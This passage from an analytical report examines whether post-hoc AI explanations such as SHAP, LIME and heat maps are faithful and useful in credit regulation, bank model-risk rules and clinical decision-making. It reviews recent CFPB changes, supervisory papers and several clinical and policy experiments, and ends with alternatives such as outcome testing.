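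The bureau then examined some lenders that use credit scoring models, including models built with AI. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published that January, covers selected examinations. *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), an article in the law-firm publication Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the report the bureau's clearest direction so far on several matters, including how lenders derive refusal reasons from machine learning models. According to the article, lenders would have to test and validate those reasons rigorously.

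Four months later, the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular, a 2023 circular on its sample refusal forms, and dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. It wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its own enforcement. A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law, but the bureau's guidance no longer includes the note that told lenders to validate their explanation tools.

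A further change affects the main alternative to explanations, looking at a model's results. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without good reason. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau removed the provisions supporting this doctrine from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule.

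Some states still apply the doctrine under their own laws. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey's rules as an example and predicts that states and private lawsuits will take over some of the enforcement.

### Model-risk rules for banks

Banking supervisors want explanations for a different reason, which is to make sure that a bank understands the models it depends on. In a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as the main post-hoc techniques and list five limitations of such techniques:

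- An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- Nobody has a generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The list is accurate and includes a warning that the European guidance on LIME and SHAP lacked. However, it does not specify which limitation affects which method, and the methods differ. Anyone who can run the model can check whether a counterfactual works, whereas SHAP's ranking depends on a comparison group. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the paper by Bordt and colleagues for the lack of a measure of correctness and mention adversarial contexts only in a note. A supervisor who reads only the table would think the problem is technical and could miss the bank's interest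 in the answer.

Two of the paper's examples could also mislead a supervisor. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that LIME gives higher weights to risk factors whose outputs stay close to the original, but those weights belong to the variations of the case. They also repeat an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer learns from SHAP that driving history had a "40% impact" on her premium. SHAP produces amounts, some of which can be negative. If her driving history adds £80 to the premium and her type of car takes off £60, somebody has to decide how to turn these into percentages.

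Most of the paper is about model-risk rules, which govern how banks document, check and supervise their models. Few of them mention explainability, but many are hard to follow without it. Under these rules, directors should understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers should document its assumptions and logic, and independent validators should judge whether it is conceptually sound. But when a model is a deep network with thousands of parameters or more, nobody can trace an output back to particular combinations of inputs.

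Buying a model from another company makes this harder. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied it. American and Japanese supervisors let banks adapt their checks when they buy a model. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and treats a bought-in model as unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

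The rules also require more scrutiny of riskier models, and opacity counts as a risk. So, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the demand for explanations is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. They propose to let banks use some models that fall short of the standard, provided that the models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. A bank would have to show this by comparing them, much as Rudin suggested in her weaker proposal. In return, it would accept safeguards such as

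- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay consistent, including tests by outsiders;
- closer human oversight and better control of data;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions;
- limits on using such models to calculate how much capital the bank must hold.

The main strength of these safeguards is that they would work even if every explanation were unfaithful. The condition for granting an exception is weaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow one only if the model's "explainability gap" is limited, but their own table reports that there is no accepted measure of correctness, and without one nobody can measure the gap reliably. They also suggest requiring several explanation methods for complex models. That would help a supervisor who sees all the results and can ask why they differ. But if the bank chooses which result to show a customer,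 requiring more methods gives it more explanations to choose from.

The Canadian supervisor OSFI published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the November 2023 draft. In that draft, OSFI expected validators to make sure that the people concerned can understand a model. This expectation doesn't cover whether an explanation is faithful, so a validator might accept a clear SHAP chart without checking it against the model.

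### Explanations and wrong advice in medicine

Explanations may mislead doctors even in hospitals, where they should work better than in banks because doctors and the makers of diagnostic tools mostly share an interest in getting the diagnosis right. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reviewed current techniques, argued that they do not work well enough, and described failures that could mislead a doctor deciding about a single patient. They recommended thorough validation of the models themselves, at the institution that developed them and elsewhere, and cautioned against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

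The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU have both asked for explanations of medical AI without specifying how faithful those explanations must be. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the FDA called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk medical devices to let the people who supervise the devices interpret their output.

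In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) describe the regulators' guidance more ambitiously, as meant to reduce the harm from a model's errors. They tested whether explanations do this in a randomised study of 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. The AI advice they saw came partly from a standard model and partly from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map of the chest X-ray.

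| | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by eleven percentage points, and adding heat maps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect". The margin of error for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

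The heat maps showed the flaw. According to Malcom and Smith, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still followed the advice. So even an explanation that reveals the problem may not help a busy doctor, and a regulator who checked only for faithfulness would miss this failure.

An earlier experiment on choosing antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, had a similar result. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7% of the time without a recommendation, but only 26.2% when they saw a wrong one with an explanation based on the patient's features. Explanations of correct recommendations had no measurable effect. The significant drop was relative to having no recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanation did more damage than the wrong recommendation alone.

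Heat maps also seem to add little when the advice is good. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, only eight studies, about 16% of the total, had a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

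Studies often cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they had a model's predictions and SHAP values, but they received both together, so SHAP's contribution is unknown.

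Written reasoning produced the most favourable result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more than those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning.

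Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain format. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The advantage persisted in one analysis that adjusted for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists also followed the advice about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

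None of these results shows what happens when a correct recommendation comes with an unfaithful explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a design that could test this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions of the inputs and gave clinicians the resulting explanations without telling them they were faulty. A regulator could ask for the same test before accepting a tool, because if clinicians find real and shuffled explanations equally convincing, they aren't checking the model's reasoning.

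### What developers did with a written policy

A duty to explain also depends on the people who have to carry it out. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 194 graduate students a policy and asked each to write two explanations for an imaginary device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. One explanation was to cover the device in general and the other a single result. The task was designed to take about eight hours. Most of the students had worked, interned or done research in data science or software.

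In the first experiment, 124 students each worked under one of six versions of the policy. Half of the versions contained only a sentence from the US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and the others added a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the purpose as helping people work with AI, some gave it as preserving people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy, and compliance counted towards their grade.

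The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Grading increased compliance with most requirements, but only 20% of the graded students reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read. Only four explanations of single results in the study met this standard, and no student met it in both explanations.

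Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. In the first experiment, nearly all explanations of single results highlighted parts of the eye photograph, often with no description of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another complained that engineers "should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation". A few students did well, including one who told the patient what the scan showed, how serious it was and whom to see next.

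These results have limits. The students had no access to doctors or patients, which a company's team would probably have. The researchers, rather than nurses or patients, judged whether the explanations made sense. The second experiment also told students whom they were writing for, so grading may not account for all of the improvement. The study measured compliance and clarity, not faithfulness. Still, it shows that a company could formally comply with much of a detailed policy while telling patients almost nothing they can use.

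### Documented and predicted harm

The clinical experiments show that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate and that an explanation often fails to prevent this. They used written cases, so no patient was harmed. There is no publicly known case of an unfaithful explanation of an AI system's advice leading to a patient's injury.

No court or regulator is known to have found that SHAP or LIME gave a refused loan applicant a reason the lender's model had not used. The closest example in the legal sources is a settlement, described by Steptoe, between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student lender. It concerned the risk that the lender's AI models would harm Black people, Hispanic people and noncitizens more than others, rather than false explanations of the models.

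The lack of known cases is weak evidence that explanations are accurate. An applicant cannot rerun the bank's model, so if she receives a plausible but false reason, she will probably believe it. The bank may not know the reason is false either. Only someone who compares notices with the model would find the error, and the examinations most likely to do this have lost much of their federal support.

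The largest predicted harm is to the financial system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that models nobody can explain "could potentially contribute to heightened systemic risk", but they give no example of a bank that failed for this reason.

### Alternatives to relying on explanations

Requiring inherently interpretable models by default would remove the need for a separate explanation. Bordt and colleagues see this as the only solution for legislators who want to leave companies no discretion. For decisions based on tabular data, these models are often only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, although newer models have widened the gap. But an interpretable model protects applicants only if someone outside the bank reads it. The rule should therefore require the bank to give an examiner the formula, and specify which group applicants are compared with when a notice gives reasons.

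If nobody can read a model, a regulator could require banks to test their explanations by changing the model's inputs, including sensitive ones that the notice leaves out. This would have revealed the role of the woman's postcode. Standard measures of faithfulness can disagree, so the regulator has to choose the test in advance, or the bank will also be able to pick the one that suits it. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests also testing explanations with the people who will read them, since the students in it often claimed to comply when they clearly had not.

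Outcome testing doesn't rely on explanations. Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 applications through a bank's model twice, changing only the postcode, and 90 decisions change. The postcode mattered in those 90 cases, whatever reasons the bank listed in its notices. This test would find nothing if the bank had removed postcodes but used shopping habits that reveal where people live, so the examiner should also compare groups. She could check whether the bank approves the same share of each group (demographic parity), or the same share of the people in each group who would repay (equal opportunity).

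Bordt and colleagues recommend such tests and stress that the examiner should choose the data. They also admit that nobody yet knows how many of the legally relevant facts an examiner can establish just by running a model. In medicine, Ghassemi and colleagues follow the same logic when they propose validating models. The biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues misled clinicians despite the heat maps, but a developer who broke down its errors by age would quickly have seen that it predicted pneumonia too often in the oldest patients.

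Outcome tests are an imperfect replacement for explanations. They measure how a model treats many people, so a refused applicant can't learn from them why it refused her. They also need laws that attach consequences to their results, and a US examiner who finds that a model approves far fewer people in one group has had less federal law to act on since July 2026.

The last option is to limit what opaque models may do, through measures such as the supervisors' proposed caps on capital calculations or the "no-go" zones that Witzel and colleagues want. Limits contain the damage from undiscovered errors, but they can also exclude useful models. In the hospital trial, the standard model improved diagnoses even without an explanation, so banning unexplained models there would have made the clinicians less accurate.

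### What an imperfect explanation can still do

Some philosophers think the criticism of post-hoc explanations has gone too far. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations are not a "silver bullet" but argue that they are still a useful way to deal with black boxes in medicine.

Bordt and colleagues call explanations useless to an examiner who can run the model, but a credit applicant can't run it, and the bank's notice may be all she has. If the notice lists missed payments and she has never missed one, she has found an error in her file, whether or not SHAP ranked the reasons correctly. A stated reason also commits the bank to a position. If the bank blames her short credit history, her lawyer can ask how many people with equally short histories it accepted.

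This defence works only for the facts the notice mentions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the method had ranked the factor containing the error too low to appear. A bank could reduce this problem cheaply by sending the applicant all the facts its model used about her, along with its reasons, and rerunning the model when she corrects one. She could then catch a wrong figure for her debts even if the explanation was unfaithful. She still couldn't discover that the bank had refused her because of a correct postcode, so an examiner with access to the model would have to look for that.
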